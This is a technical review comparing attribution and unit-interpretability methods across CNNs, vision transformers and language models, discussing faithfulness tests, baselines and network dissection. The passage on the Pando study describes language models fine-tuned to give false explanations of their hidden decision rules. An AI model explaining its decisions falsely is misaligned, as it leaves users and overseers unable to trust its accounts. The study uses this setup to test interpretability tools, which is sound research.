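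Different kinds of maps also score well on different tests. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) compared nine methods on bird photographs, and Grad-CAM had the best deletion score but only the sixth-best insertion score. Most of the other methods were networks with built-in explanations, so the networks differed too. Klein and colleagues avoided this problem by running many tests on each network and measuring how much a method's rank varied between tests. For the faithfulness tests, the average standard deviation was 3.35 places on ResNet-50, 3.31 on EfficientNet-B0 and 3.45 on the transformer DeiT. Random ranks among 14 methods would give about 4. The ranks therefore vary widely between these tests on all three networks, so the problem isn't specific to transformers.

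### The same design with different training

Jain and colleagues also changed how ResNet-50 was trained while keeping its architecture. They used LIME, which covers parts of the image and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, to find the most important patches. They then removed those patches and counted how often the prediction changed. For comparison, they removed the patches LIME had selected for a second ResNet-50 with a different seed, the patches it had selected for a ViT, and random patches. On the ordinary ResNet-50, all four choices changed the prediction at about the same rate, so the test couldn't distinguish LIME's explanations of that network from random patches.

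Jain and colleagues then trained another ResNet-50 on images with a random half of the patches blacked out. On this network, its own explanations did best, and the test distinguished between the four choices. Training on incomplete images made little difference to the ViT with dropped tokens. The sensitivity of CNNs to black patches therefore depends on their training as well as their architecture. But the retrained ResNet-50 is a different network, so its results don't establish which explanations were right for the original.

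Networks can also learn from different kinds of data. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, compares 11 attribution methods on ResNet-50, a ViT trained on labelled images, and CLIP, whose image network is also a ViT but learned by matching images with text. The benchmark covers 5,000 ImageNet pictures and ten sets of medical images. In the overall ranking, SmoothGrad came first on ResNet-50, eleventh on the ViT and seventh on CLIP. On the same networks, in the same order, Grad-CAM came fourth, first and second, and Occlusion came third, fifth and first.

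Kowsar and colleagues attribute the differences between the ViT and CLIP to training because, according to the main text, both use the same ViT-B/32 design. However, the supplement lists a ViT with 16-pixel patches for ImageNet, while CLIP's patches are 32 pixels wide, so the ViT has four times as many patches. The networks also had different fine-tuning for the medical images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

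The published ImageNet scores allow a rough check of whether the two ViTs rank the methods more alike than a ViT and a CNN do. This check should leave out guided backpropagation, which passes only positive gradients back through each ReLU. The standard ViT and CLIP use other activation functions, so the method reduces to the plain gradient there, and the two have identical insertion and deletion scores on both networks. These are the rank correlations for the other ten methods:

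| Measure | ViT and CLIP | ViT and ResNet-50 | CLIP and ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Deletion | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Stability under small changes | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

The insertion rankings of the ten methods are nearly the same on all three networks. For deletion and stability, the rankings on the two ViTs are somewhat closer to each other than either is to the ranking on ResNet-50, which suggests that architecture has some effect beyond training. However, ten methods are too few to be confident about such small differences. How closely the rankings agree depends more on the measure used than on which networks are compared.

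The medical images produce much of the difference in the overall ranking. On ImageNet, SmoothGrad, a gradient method, is the best method for CLIP in the main ranking table, with an average rank of 2.83 against 5.33 for Occlusion. Kowsar and colleagues suggest that gradient methods do poorly on CLIP because it learned to match images with text and not to separate visual classes, and that Occlusion avoids the problem by not using gradients, but then gradient methods should struggle on ImageNet too. The averages are uncertain, however. In the supplement, SmoothGrad's average rank on the same images is 5.50, and two of the six measures have identical values for every method, so one result apparently counts twice.

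Adversarial training can change a network's gradients without changing its design. Developers alter each training image slightly, in the way that most increases the network's error, and then train on the altered image. A small change of size ε can increase the error by at most about ε times the length of its gradient with respect to the pixels, so this training favours networks with small gradients. Kowsar and colleagues cite work by Etmann and colleagues and by Tsipras and colleagues, which found that such networks have smoother gradients that agree better with what people see in the image.

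Noisy gradient maps are therefore partly a result of ordinary training. But clearer maps aren't necessarily more faithful. Adversarial training may lead the network to use different features that make more sense to people, which could be why its maps look better. The ordinary network's maps could be just as accurate if that network relies on fine, noisy patterns.

### Random weights, known causes and matched training

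Researchers can erase what a network learned without retraining it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones, in one layer at a time or in progressively more layers, and compared the maps before and after. For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights must change an explanation based on the gradient. A map that hardly changes after the weights are randomized comes mainly from the image and the architecture. A related check is to train a network on shuffled labels and compare its maps with those of a normally trained network.

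According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed the check of whether their maps depend on the trained weights. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among those whose maps did not. The result can depend on how researchers compare the maps, since some similarity measures showed clear differences between maps that looked alike to people. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the check to a transformer called HiT, starting with the deepest layers. The maps changed a lot, though Pearson correlation showed more similarity than rank correlation.

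*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome of the random-weight check depends on the images. If a picture contains one object on an empty background, a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of that object's edges. The paper instead uses pictures with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and compares a network trained to name the shape with one trained to name the digit. A good map should highlight a different object for each network. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed this version of the check, so failing the original doesn't prove that a method is insensitive to what the network learned.

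Passing the check isn't enough either. On the wafer maps, Grad-CAM on ResNet-18 highlighted nearly the same upper-left area for all nine classes, while on DenseNet-121 it usually highlighted one of the lower corners. Such a heatmap might well change when the weights change, and so pass the check, even though it barely responds to the image.

We can test whether a map is right by using pictures where we know which features determine the network's output. The task with shapes and digits is one example. Zhou and colleagues (2021) changed existing datasets so that a network could reach high accuracy only by using features they had chosen. Hesse and colleagues built FunnyBirds (2023), a dataset of computer-generated birds made up of separate parts. They can generate the same bird without its beak or wings and record how much the class score falls. The new picture has no blacked-out area, so the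 test doesn't have to fill in missing pixels artificially.

These tests still need care when the architectures differ, because the designer knows which feature determines the label but not how each network detects it. If a red triangle marks the class, one network might use its colour and another its corners, so accurate maps for the two would highlight different pixels. Scoring whole parts instead of pixels partly avoids this problem. A method that succeeds on simple generated pictures may also fail on photographs, where the evidence is more spread out and the background often helps identify the class.

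Matched training addresses the remaining differences between networks. Jain and colleagues trained their ResNets and ViTs on the same images with the same simple alterations (random crops and horizontal flips), but followed a separate published training procedure for the ViTs. Identical settings wouldn't necessarily be fairer, because a procedure that suits a CNN can leave a ViT poorly trained.

A more informative experiment would train a CNN and a ViT on ordinary images, and another of each on images with missing patches, using several seeds for each of the four combinations. Researchers would apply the same attribution methods to every network and test them with several replacements for missing pixels and a random order as a baseline. If each architecture kept its own ranking of methods under both kinds of training, that would point to the architecture. If the rankings changed with the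 training in the same way for both architectures, training would be the better explanation. Rankings that changed mainly with the replacement would point to the test. Image researchers rarely have such a set of networks, but some language models with different architectures share the same training data.

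## Does input attribution work as well on language models as on image models?

Attribution can find the words that drive a language model's output, but the results depend heavily on how a method represents a missing word. This problem is milder with images, because a photograph can fade gradually to black and every step is still a picture. Text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and there is no word halfway between "good" and nothing. Gradient methods therefore work on the embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token, although most points between two embeddings don't correspond to any word.

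### What stands for a missing word

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline input that contains no information. For text, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) recommends all-zero embeddings. Training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector should mean no importance, even though it isn't a valid input. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) points out that a zero vector could still lie close to the embedding of a meaningful word.

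Some models have a token that may serve as a better baseline. BERT, an early language transformer, learned by filling in words hidden behind a special mask token, so this token should favour no particular word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured how close a model's output was to zero on inputs containing only mask tokens or only padding tokens. With 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 for masks and 1.12 for padding. With one token, both were about 1.4, so the mask isn't always neutral.

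Most chatbots were trained to predict the next token and never saw masked tokens in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to restore masked tokens instead, which gives it a learned representation of "no information at this position". Whether a language model has such a representation therefore depends more on its training than on its architecture.

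Deleting the word altogether creates another problem because it can break the grammar, and the model may react to that as well as to the missing word. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of "This movie is great", which becomes "This movie great". *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) proposes averaging the model's output over likely replacements for the word, weighted by BERT's probabilities. This keeps the text natural, but the attribution then measures how the word compares with its plausible alternatives.

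Unnatural inputs can distort both explanations and the tests used to evaluate them. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that a network's response to such inputs depends partly on its random starting weights. In experiments on six text datasets, LIME and Integrated Gradients did not consistently beat a random search for the most important words.

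### One sentence, three answers

Leave-one-out attribution removes one word at a time and measures how far the score falls. Input×Gradient multiplies each word's embedding by the gradient of the score. The two methods can give different results even for a very simple model.

Suppose that a model scores how positive the phrase "a slow but wonderful, moving film" is. "Wonderful" adds 3 units of praise and "moving" adds 2, but total praise can't exceed 3. "Slow" subtracts 1. If w, m and s are 1 when these words are present and 0 when they are missing,

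score = min(3w + 2m, 3) − s.

The full phrase scores 2. For the gradients, the three variables can also take values between 0 and 1.

| Method | slow | wonderful | moving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input×Gradient | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | −1 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2 |

Input×Gradient gives both words of praise zero because making either slightly weaker wouldn't change the score, so only the negative word gets a nonzero value, even though the phrase is positive. Leave-one-out gives "wonderful" some credit but gives "moving" none, since "wonderful" alone is enough to bring the score to its limit. The two methods would agree if the score were a linear function of the words.

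Removing a word can also distort its score by making the phrase ungrammatical. Without "slow", the phrase reads "a but wonderful, moving film". If the model subtracts 0.5 for the odd wording, the score rises only to 2.5, and leave-one-out gives "slow" −0.5 instead of −1.

### Early comparisons of text classifiers

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared three architectures: a CNN, which slides filters along the text; an LSTM, which reads words in order and carries a state forward; and BERT. They trained each with five random seeds on film reviews, tweets, and pairs of sentences that may contradict each other. They scored nine variants of attribution methods on five properties, including faithfulness and agreement with words that people had marked as important.

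A gradient method came first or second in every combination of task and architecture. However, the results depended heavily on how researchers turned the gradient for a word into one number. A word's embedding has hundreds of values, compared with three colour values for a pixel. For BERT on the sentence pairs, Input×Gradient averaged 0.80 when Atanasova and colleagues took the length of the resulting vector, and 0.36 when they took the mean of its entries, in which positive and negative values cancel.

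The CNN had the highest faithfulness scores for seven of the nine variants. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that its simpler design makes it easier to explain. But BERT had already learned from a large amount of text, whereas the CNN and LSTM started with only ready-made word vectors, and this difference in training may explain part of the gap in scores.

The methods ranked fairly consistently across architectures. Their published averages give a mean rank correlation of 0.62 over nine comparisons (three pairs of architectures on three tasks), ranging from 0.30 to 0.93. The average for the eight image networks in the second section was 0.35, or 0.60 without Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. The text and image figures come from different quality measures, and some of the agreement on text arises because averaged gradients do badly almost everywhere. Still, the figures suggest that gradient and perturbation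 methods transfer between architectures about as well on text as on images. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, which caused most of the disagreement on images, need a spatial grid, which a language transformer doesn't have.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used a stricter test in which they knew the right answer. They inserted invented tokens into part of the training data and let those tokens determine the label. The resulting models labelled almost every new text with a shortcut correctly, while models without this training did no better than chance, so the shortcut must have determined the output. This table shows how often each method ranked a single shortcut token first:

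| Method | LSTM, SST-2 | LSTM, IMDB | LSTM, comments | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, IMDB | BERT, comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients, unknown-word or mask baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
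| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Input×Gradient was perfect at finding the shortcut tokens on the LSTM and poor on BERT. Gradient length was nearly perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it usually found only one of the two tokens when the shortcut needed both. LIME worked on both architectures when the shortcut was a single token, but less well when it was a pair. Bastings and colleagues trained only one copy of each model, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

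Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. Input×Gradient may fail because normalisation wipes out nearly all of its relevance. BERT normalises its embeddings before the first attention layer. If Bastings and colleagues took gradients at the vectors that enter this step, the tiny amounts of relevance left over would determine how the method ranks words. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline would then produce exactly the same ranking, because shrinking the vectors towards zero would hardly change the output. Consistent with this, the two methods have identical precision on BERT in all nine settings. If this explanation is right, the failure comes from a single operation in the architecture and not from the text.

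### Present language models under deletion tests

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a flaw in a popular test of attribution methods on chatbot-style models. The test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, so a method with higher scores keeps more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while Integrated Gradients kept 18. The random scores did better on the test, at 0.132 against 0.089.

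To correct this, Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share π of the m words:

(1/m) · Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π.

On a Llama and a Mistral model, all the methods beat random scores on average when the corrected test kept the important words, but none was clearly best. When the test removed the important words, the methods averaged between 0.490 and 0.520 on one of the two models, compared with 0.499 for random scores. Most methods beat random scores only when the test affected more than half the words. This could mean the methods rank the top words badly, or the models need much of the surrounding text to do the task at all.

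Other tests are more favourable. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) measured how each token affects the whole distribution of next-token probabilities. Their gradient-based methods beat established ones in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) studied 60 mistakes by language models. Altering the tokens picked out by relevance propagation fixed all 60, and altering those picked out by plain gradients fixed 58. Finding the few tokens behind a specific mistake may be easier than ranking all the tokens in a text. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), Integrated Gradients also tracked the effects of altering tokens less well when the comparison included every token, perhaps because most tokens have small scores that noise can easily reorder.

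### Planted rules and false explanations

A user can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested whether attribution adds anything to what the user learns by asking. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small transformer language model, to answer yes or no according to hidden decision trees. Each input described a case with ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and each tree used one to four of them. Some copies learned to explain their true rule, some learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and others learned no explanation.

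A separate language model then received ten inputs with their answers, plus the output of one tool, and proposed a rule. Another model applied that rule to new inputs to predict the fine-tuned model's answers. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly.

| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
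| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP, a form of relevance propagation | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the explanation was true, asking the model worked best. Otherwise, the gradient-based methods gave the largest gains, about 3 to 5 points, and the other internal tools added almost nothing. The 90% intervals extend about two points either way, so the gains are not much larger than the uncertainty.

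Attribution was more useful for finding the right fields than for predicting answers. Without explanations, RelP raised the score for naming the fields in the rule from 62% to 78%. But predicting answers also requires the thresholds, such as "risk above 70", which attribution doesn't reveal. With four fields in the tree, prediction accuracy was only 61% with RelP and 57% without any tool.

Zhong and colleagues also examined what the scores measure. Whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for a further 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, after allowing for the field's identity and value. For the logit lens, it accounted for a further 2%, while the field's identity accounted for 47%.

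These results show that attribution can help when a model's own explanations are unreliable, but the setting is favourable because the inputs have clearly named fields and the rules are short. A program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples did about as well as the plain gradient without using the model's internals, reaching 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with false ones. It had an advantage, though, because it searched only for trees and the rule was a tree. All 720 models share one architecture, so Pando doesn't show whether the ranking of tools would hold on another.

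### Long contexts and long answers

An image classifier produces one class score to explain, while a chatbot may write hundreds of tokens. A common solution is to explain the log-probability of the whole response R, given the question Q and a context C of documents or sentences. In *AttriBoT* (2024), the leave-one-out score of source sᵢ is

log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ).

Computing leave-one-out scores for 1,000 sources takes 1,001 runs of the model. Shapley values need many more runs, and *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports that they can also perform poorly on long contexts. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) reduces the computation by giving every token an adjustable weight in the attention mask. It then estimates all the leave-one-out scores from several terms of a Taylor series, the first of which is the gradient.

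A model can also answer from memory after a test removes the right document. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) gives this as the reason removing sources has only a limited effect for every method. The attribution may therefore be correct even when removing the source changes little.

Reasoning models write intermediate steps between the prompt and the answer. Suppose a prompt gives two prices, and the model writes down their sum and later copies it into its answer. The answer depends directly on the written sum and only indirectly on the prices. If the sum receives 0.9 of the answer's attribution, and the prices receive 0.8 of the sum's attribution, then the prices receive 0.72 of the answer's attribution through the sum. A method that measures only direct influence might give them 0.1.

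*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) adds up such paths. On two datasets, this improved the faithfulness of all five underlying attribution methods in all 40 tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, by 11% on average. On mathematics problems, the average gain was 16%. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies the same idea to models that reason about images, so that an image patch can receive credit through the text the model wrote about it.

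*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model once on the real prompt and once with the chosen tokens replaced by the end-of-sequence token, keeping the response the same. At each operation, it uses the average slope between the two runs instead of the slope at a single point. In the film example, praise rises from 0 to 5 before the limit and from 0 to 3 after it, so the average slope is 0.6. "Wonderful" gets 1.8 and "moving" gets 1.2, which together with the value for "slow" add up to the full change in the score.

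On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best deletion score of seven methods on 10 of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. The deletion test replaces tokens with the end-of-sequence token, which may favour DeltaTrace. The quality measures can also disagree, as they do on images. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, AttnLRP most often found all the sentences that people had marked as evidence but had the worst deletion score.

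### Different inputs, similar layers

Vision and language transformers share most of their design, so differences between them, such as the gradient noise in ViTs, are more likely to come from the input or the training. The baseline is another example, because text has no way to blur a word that is as simple as blurring an image patch. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces a method for language models and also tries it on ViT-B/16, where it replaces each patch with its mean colour. The resulting baseline image was almost perfectly neutral between the classes of interest, and the method carried over, although the test used only one image.

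Liang and colleagues instead kept the kind of input the same and changed the architecture. Qwen3.5-9B combines ordinary attention with a form of linear attention that carries a fixed-size memory forward. The table shows how much of the marked evidence DeltaTrace and FlashTrace recovered on each model. FlashTrace is an earlier method for long answers. The first two rows are averages over several tasks. The HotpotQA figures are the share of questions for which the method found all the evidence.

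| Evidence found (%) | FlashTrace, Qwen3-8B | FlashTrace, Qwen3.5-9B | DeltaTrace, Qwen3-8B | DeltaTrace, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts hidden in long texts | 36 | 39 | 48 | 52 |
| Chains of variable assignments | 77 | 75 | 88 | 89 |
| HotpotQA | 75 | 58 | 85 | 96 |

Both methods did about as well on the hybrid as on the standard transformer, except on HotpotQA, which has only 48 questions. DeltaTrace has its own rules for the linear-attention layers, so this doesn't mean that rules written for ordinary attention would work there unchanged. The two models also differ in training and wrote different answers. Still, the results give little sign that linear attention makes a language model harder to explain, and the type of task made a much larger difference than the architecture.

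## Why are single units easier to label in some networks than in others?

Attribution shows which parts of an input mattered, but not what the network detected in them. Researchers use dissection to try to find that out, by labelling single units with concepts such as "lamp" or "dog". Some networks have many more units with a clear label than others. The difference comes partly from how a network stores what it has learned, and partly from how many units it has and how researchers score them.

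### Labelling one unit

Network Dissection measures how well one channel of a CNN outlines a concept. This requires pictures with concept labels for individual pixels, so Bau and colleagues merged several datasets into one with 1,197 concepts. They run the network on every picture, record the channel's activation at every position, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed. Then they enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled picture and keep the pixels above the threshold.

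Let M be the set of pixels that the unit marks in this way across all pictures, and L the set of pixels that carry a concept's label. The unit's score for the concept is the intersection over union,

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|.

The unit's label is the one with the highest IoU, and the unit counts as a detector if that score is above 0.04. If the pictures contained 10 million pixels, the unit would mark 50,000 of them.

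| Concept | Labelled pixels | Overlap with the unit | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 60,000 | 12,000 | 98,000 | 0.12 |
| Ceiling | 400,000 | 15,000 | 435,000 | 0.03 |
| Chair | 150,000 | 1,000 | 199,000 | 0.01 |

The method labels the unit a lamp detector, although the unit overlaps with more ceiling pixels than lamp pixels. It is an unreliable detector, since only 24% of the pixels it marks show lamps, and it misses 80% of the lamp pixels. But high scores are hard to reach because a unit can mark only 0.5% of all pixels. Even a unit that fired only on ceilings could score no more than 50,000/400,000, or about 0.13.

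Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the labels fit the image regions that most activate each unit. For units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the labels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels that other people wrote. They accepted only 37% in the first layer, partly because the dataset has few suitable words for simple patterns. A unit can't get a good score if the dataset has no label for what it detects.

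### Detector counts in CNNs

*Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* (Zhou, Bau and Torralba) counted the object detectors in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and ResNet. It used versions of each network trained either on ImageNet, which mostly shows single objects, or on Places, which shows scenes such as kitchens and coasts.

| Network and training images | Units | Object detectors | Different objects detected |
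|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet, Places | 256 | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet, Places | 2,048 | 774 | 84 |

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, report that ResNet detects the largest number of different concepts across all kinds combined, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They suggest that deeper networks are more interpretable. However, ResNet has eight times as many units in this layer as AlexNet. On Places, 38% of ResNet's units detect some object, compared with 32% of AlexNet's, so the two are much closer by this measure than in raw counts. VGG detects the most different concepts relative to its number of units.

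Widening a layer can by itself increase the number of concept detectors. Bau and colleagues tripled the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 and replaced the layers after it with average pooling and a linear classifier. The new network had many more detectors, although its accuracy hardly changed. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts.

The size of the activation map matters too, because a coarse map can't outline a small object. *Net2Vec* (2018), which also tests how well a network's channels outline concepts, attributes GoogLeNet's lower scores to its final layer's 7×7 grid, compared with 14×14 for VGG's layer. An earlier GoogLeNet layer with a 14×14 grid did better than VGG. The gap between networks also depends on the concept, even for the best units. In examples that Bau and colleagues published from networks trained on Places, the leading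 "dog" units in ResNet, GoogLeNet and VGG score almost the same (0.22, 0.20 and 0.21), but the leading "train" units score 0.29, 0.15 and 0.13.

Training changes the number of detectors even when the architecture stays the same. AlexNet detects almost twice as many different objects after training on Places as after training on ImageNet. Bau and colleagues also dissected AlexNets trained without human labels, for example by adding colour to grey pictures. These had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and the colouring network had almost no colour detectors because its input had no colour. Starting from different random weights made little difference.

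### Why single units can be special

A label for a single unit would mean little if a random mixture of units were just as easy to label. To test this, Bau and colleagues rotated the activations of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces each unit with a weighted mixture of all 256. The mixtures detected 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on two AlexNets, ten times each, and found a clear drop in both.

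The rotation removes no information. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers on rotated activations, accuracy was 51.7%, versus 51.9% without the rotation. So AlexNet's concepts line up with its units to some degree, although the network could do its task about as well if they didn't.

The likely reason is the ReLU, which acts on each unit separately. It turns the activations (2, −1) into (2, 0). If (2, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (2.12, 0.71), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (2, −1). The result depends on which axes the ReLU acts on, so the network's units aren't interchangeable with mixtures of units. Researchers call these axes a privileged basis. Other activation functions that act on one number at a time, such as the SiLU in Mamba, have the same effect.

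ResNet applies a ReLU after each shortcut addition, so its feature maps have a privileged basis. The residual stream of a transformer doesn't have one by design. Each layer reads the stream h through a matrix W and adds its output through another matrix V. If a rotation Q turns the whole stream, changing W to WQᵀ and V to QV keeps the computation the same, because

WQᵀ · Qh = Wh.

Layer normalisation disturbs this symmetry slightly because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Training can also create preferred axes where the architecture has none. Adam, the most common training algorithm for transformers, adjusts its step size separately for each weight, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. Applying the rotation test to a residual stream would show how strongly it favours its own axes. If the number of detectors barely changed, single coordinates would be no more meaningful than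 random directions.

The neurons inside a transformer's MLP are more promising to label than the coordinates of its residual stream, because the MLP applies its activation function to each neuron separately. An unlabelled neuron is therefore still a real part of the computation but has no simple description, whereas an unlabelled residual stream coordinate may just be an arbitrary axis.

### More features than units

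A privileged basis doesn't guarantee one concept per unit. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have units by giving the features overlapping directions. Two units can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

| Active feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Car | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| Lamp | −0.50 | −0.87 |

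To read off a feature, a later layer can take the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and apply a ReLU. If only "dog" is active, the dot product is 1 for "dog" and −0.5 for the other two features, which the ReLU sets to zero. If "dog" and "car" are active together, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well only if few features are active at the same time.

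No rotation can give each of the three features its own unit, because there are only two units. If the only problem were an arbitrary basis, the right rotation could restore single-concept units. Wider layers have more units, so they should be easier to label, provided that the number of features doesn't grow as fast.

### Units without a map

Network Dissection compares areas of a picture, so it needs a spatial map for every unit. An MLP neuron in ViT-B/16 has an activation for each of the 196 patches, which form a 14×14 grid. Researchers can analyze this grid like a CNN's feature map, but it doesn't include the class token. In ViTs that store information about the whole image in background tokens, a neuron may also respond to a dog at a patch that shows only sky.

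CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2023, needs only one activation per picture for each neuron, not an activation map. It uses CLIP to score how well each picture matches each word in a list, then labels the neuron with the word whose scores best follow the neuron's activations across the pictures. This works for both CNNs and ViTs, but it doesn't check where in the picture the neuron fires, and CLIP's errors can lead to wrong labels.

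For language models, researchers usually have another language model write the label. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the two main systems. In OpenAI's 2023 system, GPT-4 reads texts that activate a neuron and proposes a label. A simulation then predicts the neuron's activations from the label alone, and the label scores well if the predictions match the real activations. EleutherAI's Delphi instead asks a model which texts should activate the neuron, which makes scoring about 150 times cheaper.

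An IoU of 0.12 for a CNN channel and a prediction score of 0.12 for a language-model neuron measure different things, so these methods can't show whether image models or language models have clearer units. Even among image models, the result depends on the measure used. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores how clear and how similar a unit's example images are. ViTs usually scored lower than CNNs, and smaller, less accurate CNNs usually scored lower than larger, more accurate ones.

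### Asking people about nine networks

Human judgments offer a more direct comparison. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested 767 units from nine networks on more than 1,900 people. Participants saw nine pictures that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new pictures they thought activated it more, so guessing would be right half the time. For the ViTs, the study used only units from the MLP layers.

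People answered about 80% of the questions correctly for each of the nine networks, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, a CNN from 2014 and the smallest of the nine. ConvNeXt, a modern CNN with 13 times as many parameters, was slightly harder to interpret, as were the ViTs. Training on 400 million pictures instead of about one million didn't make networks easier to interpret either.

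The 80% is also an overestimate of how well people understood the units, because the two new pictures came from the extremes of each unit's activations. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two ResNets using pictures with slightly less extreme activations, accuracy dropped sharply. A label based on the pictures that activate a unit most may therefore be a poor description of its ordinary behaviour.

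In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues found a flaw in the comparison. They replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People should then have been right half the time, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, apparently because they could rule out the wrong picture when it resembled the weakly activating examples.

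In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the ViT 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which puts the ViT ahead by about three points. Another possible correction is to divide each network's gain by the room for improvement above its baseline, which was smaller for ResNet-50 because its baseline was higher. This gives 23/40 (0.58) for ResNet-50 and about 26/46 (0.57) for the ViT. The safest conclusion is that the two networks showed no clear difference on this test.

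### Scoring 835 networks automatically

Human tests are too expensive for whole networks. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two pictures look. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be a new picture's average similarity to the strongly and weakly activating examples. The program's probability of choosing correctly is

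p = σ( α · [ (s⁺ − s⁻ for the right picture) − (s⁺ − s⁻ for the wrong picture) ] ),

where σ turns any number into a probability and α is a constant fitted to some of the human answers. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of new pictures. It has a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores for single units, close to the 0.82 that noise in the human answers allows. The program also predicted which untested units people would find easy or hard.

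Zimmermann and colleagues applied the score to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The network averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. This conflicts with the SemanticLens result for CNNs, where less accurate networks were harder to interpret. Many of the differences between networks came from a minority of units with scores near chance, while the best units scored about 0.95 in almost every network.

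Wider layers had higher scores, as superposition would predict, but width is correlated with depth and other design choices. Units in linear and convolutional layers scored slightly higher than those in normalisation layers.

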